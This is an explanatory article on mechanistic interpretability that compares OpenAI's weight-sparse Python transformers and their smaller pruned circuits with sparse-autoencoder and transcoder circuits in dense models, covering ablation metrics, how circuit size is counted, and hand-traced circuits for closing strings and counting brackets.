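# Weight-sparse transformers compared with sparse-autoencoder and transcoder circuits in dense models

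## Transformers, circuits and three kinds of sparsity

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and activations, which steps lead from an input to an output. Researchers usually study circuits, which are small parts of the network that each carry out one behaviour, such as closing a Python string with the same quotation mark that opened it. Circuits are hard to find in ordinary language models because nearly every unit connects to thousands of others and most units take part in many unrelated computations.

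Two lines of research address this tangle with sparsity, which means making most of the numbers involved zero. One leaves an ordinary, "dense" model unchanged and uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or transcoders to describe its internal activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The other trains a new model in which most of the connections do not exist. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by zeroing all but the largest weights after every training step. Both lines produce small, similar-looking diagrams of nodes and arrows, but the zeros are in different places, and a node in one diagram can stand for hundreds of times as many weights as a node in the other.

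### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that remains a standard test subject, has a width of 768 and 12 layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer's effect on a token's vector x as two additions:

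x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each sublayer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. This vector is called the residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a residual channel. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for every possible next token.

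Attention moves information between tokens. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector at every token. The dot product of a token's query with an earlier token's key determines how strongly the later token attends to the earlier one. The head averages the value vectors, weighted by attention strength, and a fourth matrix writes the result back into the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens a head reads from, and the values and output matrix determine what information it copies. An attention channel is a single coordinate of a query, key or value vector.

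The MLP processes each token separately. In GPT-2 Small it has 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 residual channels, passes it through a nonlinear function that pushes negative values towards zero, and adds the result back to the 768 channels through a second set of weights. Each neuron therefore has 1,536 weights, and the model's 36,864 neurons have about 57 million in total, practically none of which are zero in a dense model like this one.

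### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes 57 million weights hard to understand, whereas they would only be tedious to read if each neuron stood for one concept. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out and demonstrated in very small networks. Under this hypothesis, a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a model stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Allowing this overlap makes room for many more features because a space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

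In their smallest example, the network must store five features in two dimensions. When the features are active most of the time, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, meaning each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four features as two opposed pairs. At 90 percent, it stores all five as a pentagon.

This arrangement makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, each neighbour reads 0.31 although it is absent. The other two read −0.81. A nonlinear function with a suitable threshold removes all of these false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse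 enough that such combinations are rare.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that the networks people train may be noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse networks, but warn that it is very unclear how far results from toy models carry over to real ones. Both lines of research still start from this idea. An SAE or transcoder is meant to recover the units of the hypothetical larger network from a trained model, while weight-sparse training is meant to produce something like that network directly.

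A separate difficulty is choosing which directions to inspect. Rotating a dense model's residual stream doesn't change what the model computes if the weights that read from the stream undo the rotation, so no individual channel is special. In an MLP, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that neurons form a privileged basis. Weight sparsity gives the residual stream a privileged basis too, because a rotation would fill in the zero weights. This makes the individual channels of a weight-sparse model natural things to study.

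### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the model, expands it into a long list of feature activations f, and rebuilds x from the list. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, here with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) and with E for the encoder matrix, D for the decoder matrix, and b and c for constant offsets:

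f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The last term is the sum of the absolute values in f, and λ sets its weight. The dictionary has many more features than the vector has entries. With a typical expansion factor of 32, a model of width 1,000 gets about 32,000 features. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. With k = 32, x̂ is a weighted sum of 32 columns of D.

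A transcoder has the same two layers and a different target. Its x is the input of an MLP layer, and it must predict what the layer puts out:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

ŷ = D f + c

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

An SAE describes a model's activations at one point, while a transcoder imitates what one layer does. The difference matters when tracing a computation through an MLP. With one SAE before the MLP and another after it, the original MLP still connects their features. A typical SAE feature is a dense combination of very many neurons, so the path from one feature to the next runs through all of them, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider one whose neurons are the features.

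Both tools make a model easier to read by approximating parts of it, so any circuit built on x̂ or ŷ also lacks whatever the approximation fails to capture. A transcoder can also match a layer's output while computing it differently. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) argue more generally in *Sparse Transformer* that, without known true units to compare against, nobody can tell whether the model uses a learned feature or the feature is an artefact of the reconstruction.

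### Activation, circuit and weight sparsity

Both research lines use the word "sparse", but they mean different things by it. Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. SAEs and transcoders enforce activation sparsity. People who study circuits want circuit sparsity, which weight sparsity provides if one accepts the model's own neurons and channels as the features.

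The guarantee holds because a weight is the same for every input. If the weight from a residual channel to a neuron is zero, the channel's value is multiplied by zero and adds nothing to that neuron's input, whatever the text. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as neurons with a few dozen connections each, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

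Sparse activations do not guarantee sparse connections. Suppose there is an SAE on each side of an MLP, each with 32,000 features, of which 32 are active on any token. At most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of features can matter on that token, but the next token has a different set, drawn from about a billion possible pairs. The training objective does not push the links between features to zero. Farnik and colleagues describe ordinary SAEs as having sparse features on both sides of the MLP and a dense computational graph between them.

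The weight of the direct link from a transcoder feature in one layer to a feature in a later layer is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector. Two vectors with hundreds of nonzero entries almost never have a dot product of exactly zero, so in transcoders, too, nearly every feature has some link to nearly every later one. Many of these links are interference weights, side effects of superposition that do nothing useful in the model's computation.

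A model with built-in activation sparsity can also have dense weights. In the language model of Korznikov and colleagues, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire at a time, but even a neuron that is inactive on almost every token has connections to all 256 residual channels.

Connections can also be made sparse without zeroing weights. Farnik and colleagues train a pair of SAEs around an MLP with an added penalty on the Jacobian, the table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE. The penalty pushes most of the table close to zero, which is a weaker guarantee than a zero weight provides. But a zero weight rules out only the direct connection, and two nodes may still affect each other through a third. Sparse connections also do not ensure that each node represents a single concept.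 Gao and colleagues report that in their harder tasks concepts are still spread over several nodes, though much less than in dense models.

### Nodes, edges and ablation

Much of the field's vocabulary for testing circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then has John hand a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. If the model's computation is viewed as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them, a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The circuit they found for this task consists of 26 attention heads.

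The definition does not specify what a node is. For Wang and colleagues, it is a whole attention head at one token position. In SAE and transcoder work, it is usually a feature. Gao and colleagues use the smallest parts available as nodes: individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

Researchers test a circuit by ablating every node outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. Ablating a node means fixing its value so that it no longer depends on the input. Zero ablation fixes the value at 0. Wang and colleagues found that this gives noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the node's average value as a constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, which fixes the value at its average over a reference set of texts.

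The choice of reference texts changes how hard the test is. Anything constant across them survives the ablation, so a circuit doesn't have to compute it. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the task sentences would have preserved the useful fact that one name occurs twice. Gao and colleagues average over the whole pretraining distribution of Python code, which makes the test demanding because a circuit must include parts that stay constant within a task but vary elsewhere.

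Activation patching replaces a node's value with the value it takes on a different input, usually a nearly identical prompt with a different correct answer. It is good at locating the parts of a circuit that distinguish the two prompts, but it misses computation common to both. In one of Gao and colleagues' Python tasks, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them misses all of the circuitry that copies the name, even though the model needs that circuitry. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

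### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness, faithfulness

Two interventions do most of the work in evaluating a circuit. Keep the circuit and ablate the rest, and the result is a test of sufficiency. Ablate the circuit and keep the rest, and it is a test of necessity. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, write both in terms of a task score Q, the average logit of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones:

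sufficiency = Q(circuit alone) / Q(whole model)

necessity drop = Q(whole model) − Q(model without the circuit)

("Whole model" here means the model after any sparse replacement has gone in and before pruning, so neither number registers what the replacement itself got wrong.)

A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second. If a model contains two identical mechanisms in parallel and answers correctly when either one works, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output. The score fell by only 5 percent, because other heads did the copying instead.

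They introduced completeness to catch such cases. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, and the test is to damage circuit and model in the same way and compare. For every subset K of the circuit C, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where M is the full model and F the task score. In the example with two mechanisms, let C be one of them and let K be all of C. The damaged circuit is empty and fails, the damaged model still has its second mechanism and succeeds, and the large difference exposes the omission. Checking every subset is out of the question, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random subsets made their circuit look complete. A greedy search for bad subsets found differences of up to 3.09, against an original score of 3.56.

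Later authors use "completeness" for other measurements. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024; the *Sheaf Discovery* paper) scores completeness as the task performance of everything outside the circuit. Korznikov and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer after removing the circuit by its original probability, so 0 is a perfect score. Yan and colleagues call removing the circuit a necessity test.

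"Faithfulness" is just as ambiguous. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls a circuit faithful when it performs nearly as well alone as the full model does, which is the same as sufficiency. When faithfulness is scored as a ratio, it can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48 for one circuit.

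The word is more useful if it means that the circuit works the way the model does, beyond giving the same answers. Wang and colleagues showed that a circuit can score close to the model without meeting this stronger standard. They built a deliberately naive version of their circuit that left out the backup heads, among others. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the score of their more careful circuit was 0.46 away, but random knockouts were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete.

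### Counting units and counting edges

Circuit size is the main figure reported for both methods, but the raw counts measure different things. Gao and colleagues describe the simplest possible MLP circuit as one neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to one, which gives 3 nodes and 2 edges. A transcoder feature in a model of width 768 does the same kind of job and counts as a single node in a feature circuit, although its encoder and decoder vectors have 768 weights each.

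| What is counted | Sparse neuron, one read and one write | Transcoder feature, width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 1 |
| Nodes, by OpenAI's definition | 3 | 1,537 |
| Nonzero read and write weights | 2 | 1,536 |

The transcoder feature counts as 1 node and the sparse neuron as 3 in the published counts, but the feature has 768 times as many weights as the neuron.

Yan and colleagues deal with this by reporting both the number of selected units in each circuit and the number of nonzero weights, or edges, in those units' read and write vectors. The two can differ greatly. For GPT-2 Small's "greater-than" task (completing a span of years with a later year), they replaced one MLP output matrix with a transcoder of 3,072 features. The smallest circuit that kept the full task score under zero ablation had 184,320 edges. Each feature reads from 3,072 neurons and writes to 768 channels, so the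 circuit has only 48 features. Their own method, which splits the matrix into two sparse ones, needed 12,303 edges, though in a setting that reproduced the original model somewhat less well.

Smaller counting conventions also change the totals. Gao and colleagues count the query and key sides of an attention channel as two nodes, though they say in retrospect that they should have tied them together. They also count a node once for all token positions, whereas Wang and colleagues count a head separately at each position. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that even the claim that two models share a circuit can depend on such details. When they compared a dense and a sparse model, the selected attention heads overlapped heavily under a fixed selection rule, but far less once ties between equally scored heads were broken at random.

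Edge counts are a fairer measure than unit counts of how much computation a circuit contains, but they don't measure how hard the circuit is to understand. People interpret a transcoder feature by looking at the texts that activate it and giving it a label, not by going through 1,536 weights. Counting the feature as one unit is reasonable if the label is accurate, but otherwise the count leaves out computation that still needs explaining.

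## OpenAI's weight-sparse Python models and their sixteenfold smaller circuits

Most of the evidence that weight sparsity makes circuits smaller comes from one family of small models that write Python. Gao and colleagues trained them at OpenAI, cut each model down to the parts it needed for each of twenty simple coding tasks, and counted the remaining edges. The average circuit in a weight-sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. But the dense model's circuits consisted of its own neurons and channels, so this figure doesn't compare weight-sparse models with SAEs or transcoders.

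### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues start with a GPT-2-style transformer, usually with 8 layers, a width of 2,048 and a context of 256 tokens. At that size, the layers hold about 400 million weights. They trained it on Python code that they generated with two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. The training data includes 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of code closer to ordinary Python. They hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits visible in small models, but they never tested whether it does.

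Training uses AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient. After every AdamW step, the training code keeps the same fraction of entries in each weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. The gradients and running averages stay dense, so a zeroed weight still receives an update at the next step, and it stays nonzero if its new absolute value is among the largest in its matrix. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

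The limit on nonzero weights is this tight to discourage tangled computation. A neuron needs only one weight to read a concept kept in a single residual channel, but up to twenty if the model spreads the concept over twenty channels, which leaves fewer weights for the rest of the model.

Gao and colleagues also tried a well-known alternative, which adds a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights to the training loss. On a toy language task, it gave a slightly higher loss than their method at every level of sparsity.

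The budget covers biases and token embeddings as well as the matrices inside the layers, so the researchers can widen a model while holding its weight L0 exactly constant. In their main scaling experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the number of total weights from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion and nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. A dense MLP neuron in a model of width 2,048 has 4,096 read and write weights. If 1 weight in 100 were nonzero, the neuron would keep about 40 on average. In the sparsest models, where 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, it would keep about four.

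The training code leaves at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel, because a neuron with almost no connections easily goes dead, meaning that it stops contributing anything. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would keep this rule, because it raises the loss and may keep alive some neurons the model doesn't need.

Models start out dense, and the share of nonzero weights then falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. This gradual schedule helps optimisation substantially, but only if the learning rate also rises as the model becomes sparser. Gao and colleagues multiply the usual learning rate by 1/√L0, so cutting the number of nonzero weights to a hundredth makes each step ten times larger. Training was also unstable unless they capped the size of the gradients.

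Part of the training recipe came from a bug that made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse, in both loss and circuit size, so Gao and colleagues left it in. They also ran many experiments at different times with slightly different settings, and warn that numbers from different plots are hard to compare.

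### What the other changes are for

Besides their zero weights, the models differ from GPT-2 in how they normalise the residual stream before each sublayer. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's average and so moves a channel away from zero even if nothing has written to it. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only rescales the vector, so zeros stay zero. They can also fold RMSNorm's weights into the neighbouring matrices without changing the weight L0.

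The models also have some built-in activation sparsity. A function called AbsTopK keeps the quarter of values that are largest in absolute size and zeroes the rest. It applies wherever a sublayer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and to the neurons and attention channels in between, but not to the residual stream itself. Moderate activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size beyond what weight sparsity achieved alone, but too much worsened it.

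Weight sparsity also produces some activation sparsity by itself. Residual channels are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie near zero and a few are very large. Kurtosis rose as the number of nonzero weights fell and as the total number of weights grew. They treat this as a sign of better features because, in their experience, feature quality is closely correlated with activation sparsity.

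The model has one completely dense part, a bigram table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The model adds the entries for the most recent token directly to the final logits. The table can store facts such as how often an opening bracket follows `print`, which leaves the sparse weights free for computations that need more context. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the total L0 of the smaller models, so the L0 figures evidently exclude it. Gao and colleagues accept this dense component because each entry has a simple meaning. It adjusts how likely one token is to follow another.

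The attention heads are narrow, with 16 dimensions each compared with 64 in GPT-2. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that narrow heads seem to mix fewer unrelated functions. Some of the models also have attention sinks, learned values that let a head attend to nothing in particular. The sinks made attention circuits cleaner without raising the loss much.

### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

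To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In the simplest, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, a variable starts as either an empty set or an empty string, and some lines later the model must follow the variable's name with `.add` or `+=`. In a third, a line opens a file, and the model must use the file's name to choose the next argument, `'r'` for reading or `'w'` for writing.

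The examples come in pairs, one for each answer. In the quotation task, the two contexts differ only in the opening quotation mark. The tokenizer can merge a quotation mark with its neighbours in many different ways, so the task uses strings inside brackets, where the bracket and the mark always form one token.

Several of the suite's 20 tasks overlap. About a third test whether a colon should follow, for example after `while True` as opposed to `return True`. Another repeats the set-or-string task with the variable name held fixed. All 20 concern syntax, simple copying or one property of a variable. They are therefore good tests of whether simple behaviours have small circuits, but Gao and colleagues say it is uncertain how the method would scale to complex ones.

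### Searching for the smallest circuit

Each node i has a learned number τᵢ between −1 and 1, which a step function turns into an on/off switch mᵢ. A node that is on keeps its activation xᵢ, and a node that is off takes its mean over the pretraining data, x̄ᵢ:

mᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

xᵢ → mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

The search adjusts the τ values, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

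where c sets the price of a node. Plain gradient descent can't do this. A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so a small change in τᵢ almost never changes the output and the gradient is zero. Gao and colleagues use the true step function when running the model, but substitute the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when computing gradients. This surrogate gradient is biased, but it shows the optimiser which switches are worth flipping.

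One set of switches applies to every prompt in a task and every token position. A post by Gao and colleagues emphasises that their circuits are therefore global, whereas a circuit traced on a single prompt may hold only for that prompt.

After the optimisation, the algorithm searches for the number of nodes at which the circuit exactly reaches the target loss, normally 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right token a probability of about 86 percent, while guessing between two answers gives a loss of about 0.69. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the procedure also fits a scale and a shift for the final logits. This gives the circuit a little help that isn't in the original model, and Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the step is principled in general.

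The results of pruning depend heavily on its settings, including c, the learning rate and the initial values of τ. An automatic tuner therefore makes 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, or 5,120 runs for a model on all twenty tasks. The circuits are usually poor in the first rounds of tuning and much better in the last. At every target loss, learned pruning found much smaller circuits than a simpler baseline that ranks nodes by an estimate of their effect on the task loss and keeps the top ones.

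Gao and colleagues report a circuit's size as its number of edges. They average sizes across tasks with a geometric mean, which stops one difficult task from dominating. For two circuits of 100 and 10,000 edges, the geometric mean is 1,000, while the ordinary average is 5,050.

### The sixteenfold difference

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues used the same algorithm to prune one sparse and one dense model with comparable pretraining loss. They pruned each model to a range of target losses and averaged the number of edges across tasks. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any target loss. In both models, more accurate circuits needed more edges.

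Matching the models on pretraining loss rules out the explanation that the sparse model has smaller circuits just because it is weaker and does less. Matching on loss also favors the sparse model, because weight-sparse models need far more computation to reach a given loss. A dense model trained with the same compute would be more capable than the one in the comparison.

The dense baseline is also at a disadvantage because pruning removes nodes, while circuit size is measured in edges. Suppose a circuit keeps 30 residual channels and 20 neurons that read from them. In a dense model, practically all 600 possible edges between them have nonzero weights and are counted, including any with weights so small that removing them would change nothing. In a sparse model, the same 50 nodes might have only a few dozen edges. Gao and colleagues chose to prune nodes because it is computationally simpler,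 but they say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Edge pruning could probably shrink the dense circuits considerably. It would shrink the sparse ones less, because training has already removed most of their weak connections. The factor of 16 may therefore overstate the difference in how many connections the two models need.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones even when one counts nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, retrained such models on short English stories and pruned them on three tasks. Two tasks involved choosing a pronoun that matches a name, and the third involved deciding whether a sentence should end in a full stop or a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation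 task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of their mean, which usually gave much smaller circuits, so the absolute sizes are not comparable with OpenAI's. Drori also doubts that the pruned circuits show what the models compute.

Circuits that are sixteen times smaller can still be too large to draw. The string-closing circuit has only 9 edges after some manual cleaning, but in the scaling experiment the average circuit size across all tasks ranged from several hundred edges to a few thousand. Widening a model while holding its weight L0 fixed reduced both circuit size and pretraining loss. Reducing L0 in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Training for longer lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

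### Removing the circuit

Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits are necessary. When they ablated only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed, which means the rest of the model could not compensate. Ablating larger, more accurate circuits reduced performance only slightly more, so most of the drop came from nodes already in the smallest circuits.

This result makes a complete backup mechanism unlikely. It doesn't establish that a circuit is specific to its task, since removing nodes that the model needs for all Python code would also ruin its performance on the quotation task. A stricter test would measure how much the same ablation harms the other nineteen tasks.

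The test also ablates nodes rather than individual connections, although a summary by OpenAI describes it as deleting a few edges. Ablating a node also cuts all its connections to parts of the model outside the circuit, so some of the damage could come from losing those. Testing whether the edges themselves are necessary would require removing only the weights inside the circuit and leaving the nodes' other connections in place.

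### No matched test against SAEs or transcoders

The sixteenfold comparison uses the dense baseline in its least favourable form, because Gao and colleagues did not train an SAE or transcoder to untangle it. They discuss feature circuits only in their review of earlier work, where they note that circuits of SAE features can have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Those figures come from different models and tasks, and were counted differently.

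Neurons may be a better baseline than is often assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in dense models are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. If that also held for OpenAI's small Python models, switching to SAE features would not reduce the number of units much, and the sixteenfold gap might remain. But nobody has tried it on those models, and circuits with similar numbers of units can have very different numbers of edges.

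No published study appears to have made the direct comparison as of December 2026. It would take a weight-sparse model and a dense model with equal pretraining loss, an SAE or transcoder trained on the dense one, and circuits from both for the same tasks at the same target loss. Several studies have some of these parts:

| Study | What it compares | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Single weights in weight-sparse and dense models | SAE or transcoder features |
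| Sheng and Fu | Circuits in dense and weight-sparse models that predict proof steps | SAE or transcoder features |
| Yan and colleagues | Transcoders and sparse factors of a trained dense model's weights | A model trained with sparse weights |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoder features and the strongest neurons of dense models | A weight-sparse model |
| Korznikov and colleagues | SAEs and transcoders on a model with sparse activations | Sparse weights |

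*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closest to an independent check of OpenAI's claim. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python function describing those places. They counted a description as correct if restoring the weight only where the function applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. The function also had to apply to no more than half of all token positions and keep working on new text.

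About 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from an OpenAI model passed. In a cleaner comparison, between a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained with the same architecture, 9.6 percent of the weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one. This supports the idea that weight sparsity makes a model's own parts easier to understand, by a measure that doesn't depend on pruning. However, most of the sparse models' weights still failed. The study also compares only raw weights, so, like the sixteenfold result, it doesn't show how sparse models compare with sparse-autoencoder or transcoder circuits in dense models.

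Sheng and Fu come close in another way, because their models have the same number of layers and the same width as OpenAI's usual ones. But their main comparison of circuits uses a model that keeps a quarter of its weights, and their sparsest model keeps a tenth. Both are much less sparse than models that keep 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

A matched test might not produce a single winner, because the ranking can depend on the metric. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately on dense models, but that keeping only the most active neurons, with a small learned correction, better preserved the model's predictions.

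How size is counted would matter just as much in a comparison with weight-sparse models. One transcoder feature in GPT-2 Small has 1,536 weights, which is within the range of average circuit sizes in OpenAI's scaling experiment. The weight-sparse model would almost certainly have smaller circuits if size were measured in nonzero weights, but the transcoder circuit could well be smaller if it were measured in features and the links between them. The transcoder circuit would also need some account of attention, which OpenAI's circuits include down to individual query, key and value channels.

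## Three circuits in weight-sparse models, traced by hand

Gao and colleagues tried to work out by hand what each part of the circuit does for three of their twenty tasks. They chose these tasks because the pruned circuits looked simple, and each took roughly one researcher-day. After pruning, they deleted some more nodes that barely affected the task loss, described the remaining nodes in plain language, and checked the descriptions with activation patching. They are confident about how the model closes strings and reasonably confident about how it counts brackets. Their account of how it tracks a variable's type is only partial.

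The string circuit comes from one model and the other two come from a second, whose weights OpenAI has released as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

### Closing a string

Given the input `print("Circuits`, the model must predict whether `")` or `')` comes next. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit starts at the opening quotation mark. A double quote activates one residual channel and a single quote activates another. In the first MLP layer, one neuron reads the double-quote channel and another reads the single-quote channel. Both neurons write to the same two new channels. One channel, a "quote detector", is positive for either kind of quote. The other, a "quote type classifier", is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

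This step separates two facts that attention uses in different ways. A head in layer 10 takes its key from the quote detector and its value from the type classifier. The query at the final token is a constant positive number q. Leaving out a fixed scale factor, the head's output there is

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q kᵢ)

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at token j. The key is large at the opening quote and small elsewhere, so nearly all the attention goes to that one token, however many tokens lie in between. The output is then close to the quote's own value. The head writes it to a residual channel whose sign favours one closing token or the other.

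Of the circuit's nine edges, two lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, one feeds the key, one feeds the value, and one carries the result back to the residual stream. The query needs no edge because it doesn't depend on the input. Gao and colleagues checked this simplification on the whole pretraining distribution. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, about a sixth of the increase from setting the query to zero.

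Gao and colleagues are confident in the circuit only on the task's own prompts. On ordinary Python, the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. This pattern is clean, but they picked the node as a good example and say that others are less clean. The nine edges don't fully explain the pattern, because an opening quote stays in the context after its string has ended, and with these edges alone the head would keep copying the quote's type. Other connections presumably turn the signal off. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two closing quotes, but not how it detects that it is inside a string.

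Some independent evidence suggests that the parts mean the same thing outside the task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test of single-weight descriptions to the inputs of the two quote neurons, using public Python code instead of OpenAI's prompts. The weight that carries the double-quote signal into its neuron scored 0.99, and the corresponding single-quote weight scored 0.98, both above the pass mark of 0.75.

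Another weight in the string-closing circuit makes a closing quote less likely while the string is still open. The weight scored −0.98 when its description could mention only the current token, and 0.83 when the description could also mention up to eight previous tokens. The current token wasn't enough because a quotation mark can either open or close a string. Even a high score shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

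Dense models may close strings in a similar way, but the evidence is weak. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) obtained a three-edge quote circuit in a densely trained model of GPT-2's size. It runs from the embedding through the first MLP and one later attention head to the logits, roughly the same shape as OpenAI's circuit. But Somani partly built this circuit by replacing the head's learned attention pattern with a short program and retraining the weights that read and write its values. Before that change, the search had selected two heads. Ablating both left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct, so the dense model had at least one other route to the answer.

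### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model must end a list with one closing bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is nested inside another list. The tokenizer has a separate token for a closing bracket followed by a comma, so a closing bracket on its own is unlikely to end an inner row with more rows to come.

The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to three residual channels, which a value channel in layer 2 adds together. The value channel thereby acts as an open-bracket detector.
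2. The head that owns this value channel has a query close to zero and the same key at every token, so it attends equally to everything. Its output is the average of the detector over the context. It writes this average to a residual channel that Gao and colleagues label "nesting depth".
3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth channel as its query and compares it with an attention sink. If the depth signal is strong enough, the head writes to a channel that favours two closing brackets.

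The third step turns a graded quantity into a yes-or-no answer. A sink adds a fixed term to the denominator of the attention formula. For a single attended token with score qk and a sink with score s, the token's share of the attention is

a = exp(qk) / (exp(qk) + exp(s))

This is almost 0 when qk is well below s and almost 1 when it is well above.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the context has 20 tokens. A nested list has two open brackets, so the average is 2/20 = 0.10. A flat list has one, so the average is 0.05. If qk is 200 times the average and s is 15, then qk is 20 for the nested list, which gives a share of 0.993, and 10 for the flat list, which gives a share of 0.007. The cutoff, where the share is one half, is at an average of 0.075.

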